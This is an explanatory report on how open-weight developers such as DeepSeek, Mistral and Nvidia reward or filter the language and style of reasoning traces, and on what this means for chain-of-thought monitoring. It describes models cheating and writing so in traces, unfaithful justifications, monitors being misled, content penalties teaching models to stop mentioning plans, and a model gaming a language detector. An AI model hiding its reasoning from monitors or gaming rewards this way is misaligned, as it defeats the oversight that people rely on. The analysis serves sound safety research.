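# Language-consistency and readability rewards on the reasoning traces of open-weight models

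## What is a reasoning trace, and why do some researchers want it left untrained?

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought (CoT), is the text that a reasoning model writes before it gives its final answer. A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Large language models are programs that produce text one short piece (a token) at a time. According to Nolan (2025), in *Researchers from top AI labs including Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic warn*, OpenAI released a preview of the first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and competitors soon followed. Some of those competitors publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Whoever runs such a model can read its traces in full.

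Safety researchers value the traces because a model that is about to cheat on a task will often write this in its trace. A monitor, which may be a person but is usually another language model, can read the trace and flag it. Many of these researchers want developers to avoid training the trace directly, because they fear that a trace trained to look a certain way will stop being good evidence. Several open-weight developers train it directly anyway, mostly to keep the text in one language and easy to read. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, is the best documented of them.

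### How training reaches the trace

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed stack of layers, around 100 of them in the largest models by the estimate in Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. A problem that takes more successive steps than the stack allows will defeat the model unless it can store an intermediate result somewhere. The trace is that store. The model writes the result down, reads it back in as input and carries on from there, much as a person jots down the working of a hard maths problem, the comparison that Hashim (2026) draws in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

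Developers build such a model in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with example responses, and the network learns to reproduce those responses token by token. If the examples include traces, it learns to imitate those too, including their language and style. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem instead of copying a text. A scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

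Suppose a model is asked what twelve pens cost if pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, say 1 for £8 and 0 for anything else. A trace reward is any reward or penalty computed from the text that comes before the answer. Here are four invented traces that all end in £8, with the score each kind of reward would give.

| Trace | Outcome reward | Language-consistency reward | Readability reward | Content penalty |
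|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve pens make four packs of three. Four packs at £2 each cost £8. | 1 | high | high | none |
| Twelve pens 就是四包, each pack £2, 所以 £8. | 1 | low | low | none |
| twelve pen four pack two each eight ok done | 1 | high | low | none |
| The grader's answer file is open. It lists £8, so I will write £8. | 1 | high | high | deducted |

The outcome reward scores all four traces the same. A language-consistency reward penalizes only the trace that mixes English and Chinese, while a readability reward also penalizes the telegraphic one. Both score the cheating trace, which matters most for safety monitoring, as highly as the honest one. Only the content penalty lowers its score, and a model can avoid that penalty either by no longer opening the answer file or by no longer mentioning it. People often group rewards for language, style and content together as "training on the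 chain of thought", though they affect the text in quite different ways.

A little notation makes the difference between outcome and trace rewards exact. Write x for the question, z for the trace and y for the answer. An outcome reward is R = r(y). With a trace reward added, it becomes R = r(y) + λ·s(z), where s scores the text of the trace and λ sets how much that score counts. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt moves the parameters in the direction

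(R − b) · [∇ log p(z | x) + ∇ log p(y | x, z)],

where b is the average reward for attempts at that question and p is the probability the model assigns to the text. The term for the trace is there even when R depends on the answer alone. So outcome rewards do change traces. They make whatever text tends to precede right answers more common, and the text that precedes wrong answers rarer. What they never do is prefer one trace to another when both end in the same answer. An "untrained" trace, in this debate, is an unscored one: s(z) is missing, while training still shapes the text in every other way.

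### Legible, faithful, monitorable

Three properties of a trace matter here, and each can be present without the others. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the text. Faithfulness is how well the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a monitor that reads the trace can detect or predict the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability similarly, and its definition covers harmless facts, such as whether the model relied on a hint, as well as deception or reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring). The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly. It also counts a system's actions and outputs as evidence, so a model with an uninformative trace could still be monitorable if its actions revealed enough.

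A reasoning trace can be legible without faithfully showing why the model gave its answer. In April 2025, as Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts, researchers at the AI company Anthropic slipped hints into test questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models, mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications that were easy to follow but didn't show why they had chosen those answers.

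The percentages probably overstate the problem. Exame also describes later work by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

A monitor can also fail when the trace has some real connection to the model's computation. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models look for security flaws in computer code. When they suppressed the internal signal associated with identifying a vulnerability in one of the models, DeepSeek-14B, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random signals. This is some evidence that the stated reasoning step mattered to the answer. They then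 gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human grading 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted the model's incorrect claim that null characters in a string would cause an overflow.

In a security simulation that Exame describes, the AI Security Institute used OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of violations by the related model GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. OpenAI has not published the number of records behind that comparison or an explanation, so this result is weak evidence. In a broader set of 13 evaluations, however, OpenAI found that monitors reading the trace did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors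 that saw only actions and outputs. It also found that models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. Traces usually help monitors, but a readable trace can also lead a monitor to dismiss a correct suspicion.

### The case for leaving the trace alone

In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 co-authors argued in a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, that this source of evidence is worth protecting. They base this on how transformers work and how developers train them.

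One argument is that a model's architecture forces it to write out its reasoning on hard tasks. Korbak (2025) explains in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* that information travels only upwards within one pass through the network, from lower layers to higher ones. A result in a high layer can return to the bottom for further work only through a token that the model writes. A computation with enough successive steps must therefore run through the trace, which serves as working memory. This applies only when the task is too hard to do without writing. On easier tasks the model may write reasoning that it does not rely on, and Korbak thinks that critics overstate unfaithfulness because they test on such tasks. The hint experiments do seem to use tasks of this kind, since picking up a hint doesn't require long reasoning.

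The argument shows that long reasoning must pass through tokens, but not that those tokens must be in English or any other language a person can read. The position paper's evidence for readability is the observation that people can understand the text by default. The usual explanation is that the models learned to write from human writing. Nothing in the architecture would stop a model from drifting into a private shorthand or a mixture of languages, and Astral Codex Ten notes that some Chinese models already reason in a hybrid of English and Chinese.

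The threshold at which a task becomes too hard for a model to do without writing has risen a long way. The AI Security Institute measured it with mathematics problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the tests had reached about 6 minutes. The argument still applies to tasks above the threshold, but a good deal of possible misbehaviour now falls below it.

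Korbak adds the looser, empirical point that models tend to put their plans in the trace even when they don't need to, and that in late 2025 they often failed to keep something out of it when told to. This too has weakened. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are better at leaving out specified content, though they still struggle to do so across tens of thousands of words, and the tests cover only models explicitly told to omit something. In Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the institute concludes overall that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected.

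The argument from training is more directly relevant to trace rewards. Developers train a model's answers to be helpful, polite and harmless, which pushes a model with a bad intention to keep it out of its answers. If the trace isn't scored, it isn't under the same pressure, and the intention may show there. OpenAI compares the trace to a private space where a person can think without punishment for "thought crimes". Scoring the trace for its content starts to put it under the same pressure as the answer.

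Some readers doubted that the difference was so large. In the discussion beneath the forum post that announced *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, one commenter pointed out that a user can get Google's Gemini to reason in emoji, or Claude to reason in Spanish about an English question, though neither has anything to do with reaching the right answer. If training shaped the trace only for correctness, such requests ought to fail. Another participant replied that most reasoning models go through supervised fine-tuning for instruction-following before reinforcement learning starts, so some obedience should be expected to survive. DeepSeek-R1, told not to think, was likely to go on thinking for more than a minute, while a DeepSeek model without reasoning training complied at once. The reply is fair, but it implies that earlier training shapes even a trace that no reward has ever scored, so the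 trace's freedom from training pressure is a matter of degree.

### Four threats

The position paper names four developments that could make traces less useful to a monitor.

Further reinforcement learning on outcomes may let the text drift away from legible language, since the outcome reward does not encourage legibility. Korbak says that models already use some words in idiosyncratic ways, and that nobody yet knows how much this hampers monitoring. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large training runs and found that it rose in the early steps and did not materially decline. These results are weak evidence about larger runs or other developers' runs.

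Rewards on the reasoning trace fall under the threat of direct supervision. Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors include more than penalties for bad thoughts in this category. One of their examples is training a trace to "adhere to a certain style". A readability reward fits that description exactly. A language-consistency reward fits slightly less well, since a language is not quite a style, but it is also a score computed from the text of the trace.

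Training can also affect the trace indirectly, even when the reward depends only on the answer. The same parameters produce both, so a model trained to keep something out of its answers may learn to keep it out of its trace too.

The last threat is a change in architecture that lets models do long reasoning without writing it down. This has partly happened. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had used "recurrent depth" in part of Astra. This method sends intermediate results back through the network's layers without first turning them into words. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who signed the position paper, has since written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*).

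Language-consistency rewards are hard to place in this list because they counter drift by directly supervising the trace. A developer can reasonably argue that they keep the trace readable for monitors, but a critic can also reasonably call them a first step in training the trace for appearance. Neither argument settles whether these rewards make monitoring more or less effective.

### How strong the position is

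Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to deploy it. This advice doesn't rule out trace rewards, since a developer can accept some loss of monitorability in return for something else after measuring and weighing it. In the talk a few months later, Korbak said that most interventions in this area involve complicated trade-offs, and that only measuring monitorability and using the measurements seemed to have no serious drawback. Developers have only partly adopted even these practices. An audit in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four of the indicators it looked for.

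The position paper also leaves room for training the traces. It calls it "plausible, though far from clear" that some forms of process supervision, which rewards the reasoning steps as well as the result, could make models substantially safer. It warns that a firm commitment to preserving traces as they are could get in the way of such methods. It presents monitoring as an addition to other safety research, not a substitute for it.

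One commenter on the announcement recalled that a few years earlier the safety community had favoured process supervision over outcome rewards because it teaches models to act for reasons people endorse. Others in the thread remembered much less of a consensus. One of them estimated that perhaps five to ten people at Google DeepMind were enthusiastic, and said that many at OpenAI had preferred outcome rewards because they wanted to avoid putting training pressure on the trace. The first commenter concluded that developers would break a rule such as "don't optimize against the chain of thought" as soon as doing so became useful enough, and that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* was right not to set one. That conclusion still seems sound. A more hopeful commenter agreed that the paper "doesn't commit anyone to anything" but thought that common knowledge of the danger was a start.

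The authors wrote as individuals and did not bind their employers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon, the AI Security Institute and several research non-profits. Nolan also names Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, and lists Geoffrey Hinton and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the paper's endorsers. No author came from the Chinese open-weight developers DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax or Zhipu, or from Mistral in France or the American chipmaker Nvidia, which also release open-weight models. The paper does cite the technical reports on DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

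DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, six months before the position paper, which Crouse (2025), *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, dates to 15 July. DeepSeek broke no existing agreement when it rewarded its model for reasoning in one language, and the paper's advice came from people who worked elsewhere.

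## How does DeepSeek-R1's language-consistency reward work?

DeepSeek added the reward to correct a fault in an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, using reinforcement learning alone, with no example traces to imitate. The reward came entirely from two rules. An accuracy rule compared the final answer with a reference answer, or ran the model's program against test cases. A format rule checked that the model had put its thinking between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. Neither rule scored the words between the markers.

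DeepSeek prompted the model to reason before answering but deliberately gave no advice on how to reason, because the company wanted to see what reinforcement learning would produce by itself. It also avoided neural reward models, separate networks that grade a model's attempts, because it had found that a model may learn to exploit their errors during a long training run.

Average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Although nobody scored the traces, they grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training. DeepSeek counted ten words that tend to accompany second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start, though longer traces must account for some of the increase. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000,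 and became common after step 8,000.

The traces were also hard to read, and they switched between languages. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the work, suggests that this happened because the base model's pretraining data was mostly Chinese and English. The model could reason in either language, and neither rule gave it more reward for staying in one.

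### Cold-start data

DeepSeek started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base to train R1, but this time it fine-tuned the model on a few thousand curated traces, the cold-start data, before any reinforcement learning. For many of these, R1-Zero wrote several traces per prompt, and DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, using simple rules to filter out repetition and mixed language. DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing chat model, then polished the remaining traces, following an instruction to "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." Human annotators also rewrote some traces in a conversational style, a language model applied that style to further examples, and people checked the results.

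DeepSeek was therefore shaping the language and style of R1's traces before it had a reward for either. The rewriting also went further than filtering, which only selects among traces that a model produced while solving a problem. R1 learned to imitate translated and polished traces that no model had used to solve the problem.

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* calls the motive "primarily product-driven", and it had little to do with monitoring. Users found responses more engaging when the reasoning sounded like a person thinking in the first person, and mixed languages confused them. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek concedes that this voice may elicit "unwarranted trust", and that R1-Zero's raw traces may have had potential that human preferences about reasoning would limit. According to Scientific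 American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team responded to peer reviewers' comments by describing the model in less human terms and adding technical detail, including the kinds of data the team had used.

Outside researchers had already reached a similar conclusion. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) warn that the human-like patterns in R1's traces may come in large part from data curation and fine-tuning.

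### The first reinforcement learning stage

The cold-start data did not settle the matter. Once reinforcement learning began, the traces often mixed languages again, particularly when the training prompts came in more than one language. DeepSeek responded with a third term in the reward:

R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the trace).

In the pen example, the target language is English and the mixed trace is "Twelve pens 就是四包, each pack £2, 所以 £8." If 就是, 四包 and 所以 count as one word each and the prices don't count, four of the seven words are English and the trace scores 0.57. Splitting 四包 ("four packs") into two words would lower the score to 0.50. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, and the formula doesn't specify how to count them, so whoever implements it must decide.

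The score is a proportion, so long and short traces can score equally well. It comes from a simple count, so there is no neural network whose errors the model could learn to exploit. Word order and meaning don't affect the score, so the telegraphic and the cheating pen traces both score 1.0. All of R1's reinforcement learning questions were in Chinese or English, so the reward gave the model direct practice in keeping to only those two languages.

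DeepSeek simply adds the language score to the rest of the reward, on reasoning and non-reasoning data alike. For a mathematics problem, that gives

R = R_accuracy + R_format + R_language.

In the notation R = r(y) + λ·s(z), the language score is s(z) and λ is 1. If accuracy and format are also worth 1 each, a correct answer in the right format never scores below a wrong one in the right format, however badly its trace mixes languages. The two tie only when the correct answer's trace has no words in the target language and the wrong answer's trace is entirely in it. The training algorithm can make the language term much stronger than these totals suggest, though from the totals alone it looks like a mild preference that matters only between equally good answers.

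### How the algorithm turns scores into updates

DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The usual alternative, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict how much reward an unfinished response will earn. This is hard to predict for a long trace because the model may later revise what it wrote at the start. GRPO doesn't need the second network because it has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers with one another.

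If the attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, then the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

A positive advantage makes the attempt more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The advantage is the attempt's reward R minus a baseline b, as in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, except that b is the group's mean reward and the difference is divided by the spread of the group's rewards.

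The full objective averages the following quantity over the group and pushes it as high as possible:

min(ρ_i·A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A_i) − β·D_KL.

Here ρ_i is the probability of the attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping this ratio removes the incentive to change the model too much based on one batch. D_KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. The penalty offers limited protection against slow drift in language, because DeepSeek periodically replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model.

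The advantage A_i applies equally to every token in an attempt. When a trace loses reward for a few Chinese words, its English words become less likely too. Training discourages Chinese words in particular only because, over many attempts, they appear more often in the lower-scoring traces.

Dividing by the standard deviation matters most for the language term. In the two invented groups below, accuracy and format are worth 1 each. Each group has four attempts instead of DeepSeek's 16 to keep the arithmetic short.

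| Group | Answer | Accuracy | Format | Language | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed results | correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +1.18 |
| Mixed results | correct | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.8 | +0.78 |
| Mixed results | wrong | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −0.78 |
| Mixed results | wrong | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −1.18 |
| All correct | correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +0.58 |
| All correct | correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +0.58 |
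| All correct | correct | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | +0.58 |
| All correct | correct | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.9 | −1.73 |

In the group with mixed results, correctness affects the advantage much more than language consistency does. The mean reward is 2.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.51. A correct answer gains 1.96 in advantage over a wrong one with the same language score, while a fully consistent trace gains only 0.39 over a mixed-language one. The correct answer with the mixed-language trace still has a clearly positive advantage.

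In the group where every answer is correct, the accuracy and format rewards are the same for all four attempts and cancel out when the algorithm subtracts the mean, so only the language reward affects the advantages. The mean is 2.975 and the standard deviation is about 0.043, so the attempt that scores 0.1 below the others gets an advantage of −1.73. Three right answers and one wrong one, all with perfect language scores, would produce exactly the same advantages. In this group, the model is therefore pushed away from one foreign word in ten as strongly as it would be from a wrong answer. One foreign word in a hundred would have the same effect, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference. In a group of 16 where only one trace contains foreign words, that trace would get −3.87 and the others +0.26 each.

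Without a language term, the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward, because each reward equals the group's mean. Adding the term teaches the model to prefer the attempts in such a group that stay in one language, even when every answer is wrong.

Groups like these are probably common. R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95% accuracy on the easier levels of MATH, a standard set of competition problems. If a model gets a question right 95% of the time and its attempts are independent, all 16 will be correct in about 44% of groups. As a model improves, it gets all 16 attempts right on more of its training questions, and those groups can then train it only on language. The language reward can therefore have more influence late in a run than its share of the summed reward suggests. Harder questions reduce this effect, and DeepSeek's training set included olympiad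 problems, so the calculation illustrates the effect but doesn't measure its size for R1.

### Rejection sampling and fine-tuning

After the first reinforcement learning stage converged, DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate data for the next training stage. The model produced several responses to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, which is called rejection sampling. For questions that simple rules could not grade, DeepSeek-V3 compared the response with a reference answer. DeepSeek also discarded traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, because the output was sometimes "chaotic and difficult to read". About 600,000 reasoning examples remained.

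This filter screens for readability as well as language. Traces containing code blocks were not used to train the next model, even if their English was flawless and the code was the most precise part of the reasoning.

DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of other kinds, such as writing, factual questions and translation. For some of these, DeepSeek-V3 wrote a trace to go before the answer, though a simple "hello" got none. DeepSeek instructed the model to write short paragraphs in a conversational tone, avoid technical formatting, and begin by considering who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. Human annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy.

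DeepSeek then went back to DeepSeek-V3-Base and fine-tuned it on all of the roughly 800,000 examples. Because of this restart, which Marjanović and colleagues point out, R1 does not have the parameters that the language reward adjusted in the first reinforcement learning stage. Only the traces carried over from that stage. They came from a model that had learned to keep to one language, and DeepSeek had removed those that mixed languages.

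DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 800,000 examples, but did not apply reinforcement learning to them. These "distilled" models learned by imitating single-language reasoning, so a developer who builds on one inherits the preference for reasoning in one language without having to write a reward for reasoning traces.

### The second reinforcement learning stage

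The final stage was meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful while continuing to improve its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* gives its total reward as

R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language.

R_reasoning is the rule-based reward from R1-Zero, used for mathematics, code and logic. R_general covers other tasks, such as creative writing and role-play, where answers can't be checked by rules. It is the sum of the format reward and a score from a neural reward model, a type of grader DeepSeek had avoided when training R1-Zero. R_language is again the proportion of target-language words, with no weight reducing it.

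DeepSeek used the neural graders only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it had seen a model's score from the helpfulness grader keep rising while its results on problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, got worse. The language-consistency reward is a word count, which is harder to exploit in this way only because it measures so little.

### What the language reward achieved, and what it cost

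DeepSeek tested the reward with an ablation, training a model by reinforcement learning with and without it. The main text of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward slightly reduced performance. According to the appendix, the model tested was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, rather than R1 itself, which has 671 billion. DeepSeek chose the smaller model because it also began to mix languages during reinforcement learning.

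Language consistency gradually declined in the run without the reward but stayed stable throughout the run with it. The two runs performed comparably on the mathematics benchmark, but the run with the reward did slightly worse on the coding benchmark.

DeepSeek plotted these results over about 5,000 steps but gave no table of values, so the size of the effects is only roughly known. The consistency axis runs from 0.86 to 1.00, so even the model without the reward must have kept well over four-fifths of its words in the target language, and the decay consisted of stray words and phrases in mostly consistent text. The axis for LiveCodeBench, the coding benchmark, runs from 0.38 to 0.50 and covers both runs, including their gains during training. The gap between the runs is therefore less than about 12 percentage points, and probably much less, since DeepSeek calls it slight.

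This is decent evidence that the reward does what its designers intended, but weak evidence about how much it reduced R1's performance. The small model had already learned from 800,000 examples with the mixed-language traces removed, so it started from a consistent style. A much larger model might lose more or less by giving up a second language. DeepSeek also measured only consistency and accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether the reward made the traces more or less faithful.

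A result from outside DeepSeek suggests that the drift can go much further. *Think Natively* (2025) reports an ablation on M-Thinker-1.5B, a small multilingual model also trained with a language-consistency reward. Removing the reward improved accuracy, but the model then responded to every question in English. This would not hinder a monitor that reads English, but it inconveniences users who asked in another language. Rewarding a model for matching the language of the question therefore differs from rewarding it for being readable to whoever is checking it, although the two coincide when an English speaker both asks the question and checks the model.

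DeepSeek accepted a small loss on coding problems because the reward "aligns with human preferences" and makes the output more readable. That may well be worth it for a company that shows its traces to customers. DeepSeek justified the reward by its benefit to users and did not cite safety monitoring as a reason.

### What the helpfulness and safety models read

The two neural reward models in R1's final stage treat the reasoning trace in opposite ways. DeepSeek trained each on a curated set of model responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. It also used 66,000 general questions and 12,000 aimed at harmlessness.

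The helpfulness model scores only the final summary, which comes after the trace. DeepSeek wanted to judge whether the response was useful to the user "while minimizing interference with the underlying reasoning process". Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors gave very similar advice six months later, although DeepSeek's stated concern was the reasoning itself rather than anyone's ability to monitor it. The helpfulness score is in effect an outcome reward, so it still shapes the trace indirectly, but two traces that lead to the same summary get the same score.

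The safety model scores the trace as well as the summary. DeepSeek did this to catch any risks, biases or harmful content that might arise during generation. If two attempts end in the same harmless summary but the safety model classifies one trace as harmful, that attempt gets a lower reward. Like any penalty on content, this also rewards a model that merely stops writing the harmful reasoning down.

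R1's safety reward therefore conflicts with the norm more directly than its language reward does. The safety reward may well pressure a model to hide a harmful plan, depending on what the safety model classifies as harmful, while the language reward creates no such pressure. For anyone worried about concealment, the safety term deserves more attention than the language term, although discussion of R1 and trace training tends to centre on the language term, which has its own formula and ablation.

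DeepSeek had a sensible reason to grade the trace as well as the summary, because users of an open-weight model can read dangerous instructions in either. OpenAI could leave o1's traces unscored at less risk because it did not show them to users, but an open-weight developer can't hide its model's traces. A grader that scored only the summary would not penalize a model for working out dangerous instructions in its trace and then refusing in the summary.

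It is unknown how much the safety reward changed R1's traces, but it clearly changed the answers. R1 scored 63.7% on C-SimpleQA, a Chinese test of factual knowledge, while the older DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.0%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score mainly to R1 refusing certain questions after safety training, and says R1 could have scored over 70% without that training. The training was not thorough, though, since Marjanović and colleagues found R1 more prone than DeepSeek-V3 to give out harmful information. DeepSeek published an ablation of the language-consistency reward but not of the safety reward. To test the safety reward, researchers could train one model with a safety reward based on the whole response and another with one based only on the summary, then compare how often each model's trace reveals a harmful intention behind a harmless answer.

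## Which other open-weight developers reward or filter the text of the trace?

Mistral and Nvidia have also rewarded models for keeping their traces in one language. A model that mixes languages loses much less reward under Mistral's rule than under DeepSeek's, and much more under Nvidia's. Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot have shaped traces by other means, including filters on training examples, neural graders and limits on length.

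### Mistral's small bonus

Mistral ran into the same fault as DeepSeek. When it trained models on mathematics and programming problems without any constraint on language, they often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words. In *Magistral* (2025), its report on its first two reasoning models, Mistral describes these outputs as coherent but undesirable for users. It translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian, and added a language term to the reward:

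R = 0.1 (format) + 0.9 (correct answer) + 0.1 (one language) − up to 0.1 (length).

Mistral gives a response in the wrong format a score of 0 and grades it no further. To decide on the language bonus, Mistral removes code and mathematical notation from the problem, the trace and the answer, then runs a language classifier on each. The response earns the bonus if the classifier labels all three as the same language.

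Mistral's classifier gives the whole trace a single label, so a long English trace with a few Chinese words would most likely still count as English and earn the full bonus. DeepSeek's word count, by contrast, gives the pen trace with three Chinese words a score of 0.57.

A model can also learn to exploit a test this coarse. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports this in M-Thinker, whose language reward also depends on a yes-or-no result from a language detector. Its training combines that reward with a score from a stronger judge model, which rewards reasoning that matches across languages. M-Thinker often wrote poor traces full of English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. In one example, fragments of Thai surround garbled algebra. The researchers were promoting a competing method and had a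 reason to look for faults in M-Thinker, but the example is hard to dismiss. Mistral, which used no such judge, reports very little language-switching in its model.

Mistral's training algorithm also keeps the effect of the language reward small. DeepSeek's formula divides by the spread of rewards within one group of attempts at the same question, so a single foreign word can count as heavily as a wrong answer. Mistral instead divides by the spread across a batch of thousands of attempts at many questions.

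In a group of four attempts at one question, all in the right format, if every answer is correct but one attempt fails the language check, that attempt's reward is 0.075 below the group's mean. If all four pass the language check but one answer is wrong, that attempt's reward is 0.675 below the mean. Mistral divides both differences by the same batch-wide number, so the language failure affects training only a ninth as strongly as the wrong answer.

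Mistral tested both ways of dividing and found no significant difference in accuracy or in how quickly responses grew longer, but it didn't report whether the choice affected language. As training went on, it also removed problems that the model had completely solved, which leaves fewer groups in which the attempts differ only in language.

### What Mistral's bonus may cost

Mistral reports that the bonus and the translated problems were enough to make the model follow the user's language without losing performance on reasoning tasks. The model could also reason in languages outside the translated set. However, Mistral's ablations don't include a run without the bonus, so the closest evidence on whether the bonus reduces performance is a test on translated versions of the 2024 AIME.

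| Language of question and trace | Magistral Medium's accuracy | Gap to English, in points |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73.6% | – |
| Spanish | 69.3% | 4.3 |
| French | 68.5% | 5.1 |
| German | 66.8% | 6.8 |
| Italian | 66.7% | 6.9 |
| Russian | 65.0% | 8.6 |
| Chinese | 63.7% | 9.9 |

The gaps equal one to three questions on the real test. Mistral suggests that constraining the language of reasoning may have caused them, but notes that its base model shows a similar drop. The base model was never trained with the language reward, so the reward probably explains little of the gaps. The model may be better at mathematics in English, or the translated questions may be slightly harder to understand.

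These scores are for Magistral Medium. Mistral did not release its weights, so nobody outside the company can rerun the multilingual test on them. The open-weight model is Magistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. Mistral fine-tuned it on traces from Medium that led to correct answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Small therefore began by imitating a model that had already learned to stay in the user's language.

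None of Mistral's four reward terms scores style, but its system prompt during training told the model to think in the language of the task and to be "as casual and as long as you want". Mistral found that this phrase made the model's attempts more varied, which helped it explore different approaches. DeepSeek, by contrast, had people and language models rewrite traces to make them pleasant to read.

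### Nvidia's overriding penalty

Nvidia applied its language rule at a different point in training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, built on base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. Nvidia first fine-tuned them on example responses, including many from DeepSeek-R1-0528, a later version of R1. It then ran five stages of reinforcement learning, starting with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this stage, a reward model trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses scored the quality of each attempt at a general question. Nvidia left mathematics and competitive programming for later stages.

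Nvidia removes the trace before grading, so the reward model normally receives only the question and the final answer. DeepSeek also withheld the trace from R1's helpfulness grader. Nvidia makes an exception when the model reaches this stage's 12,000-token limit before it finishes thinking. The reward model then receives the whole unfinished response. Nvidia never trained it on unfinished reasoning, and it usually gives such responses low scores, which discourages rambling.

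The language rule, which Wang and colleagues call a code-switch penalty, covers the trace as well as the answer. If the prompt is entirely in English and the response contains any non-English tokens, Nvidia replaces the reward model's score with the lowest score in the batch minus 10. The reward model's scores have no fixed range, so a fixed deduction might sometimes be too small to matter. Tying the penalty to the lowest score guarantees that a mixed-language response ranks last.

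The invented example below shows how strong this penalty is. The group has eight responses to one prompt, as in Nvidia's training, and the lowest score in the whole batch before the penalty is −2. One of the group's two best responses contains a Chinese word, so its score drops from 3 to −12.

| Responses | Reward-model score | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
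| 1, with a Chinese word | 3 | +1.34 | −2.58 |
| 1, all English | 3 | +1.34 | +0.75 |
| 2, all English | 2 | +0.45 | +0.53 |
| 2, all English | 1 | −0.45 | +0.31 |
| 2, all English | 0 | −1.34 | +0.08 |

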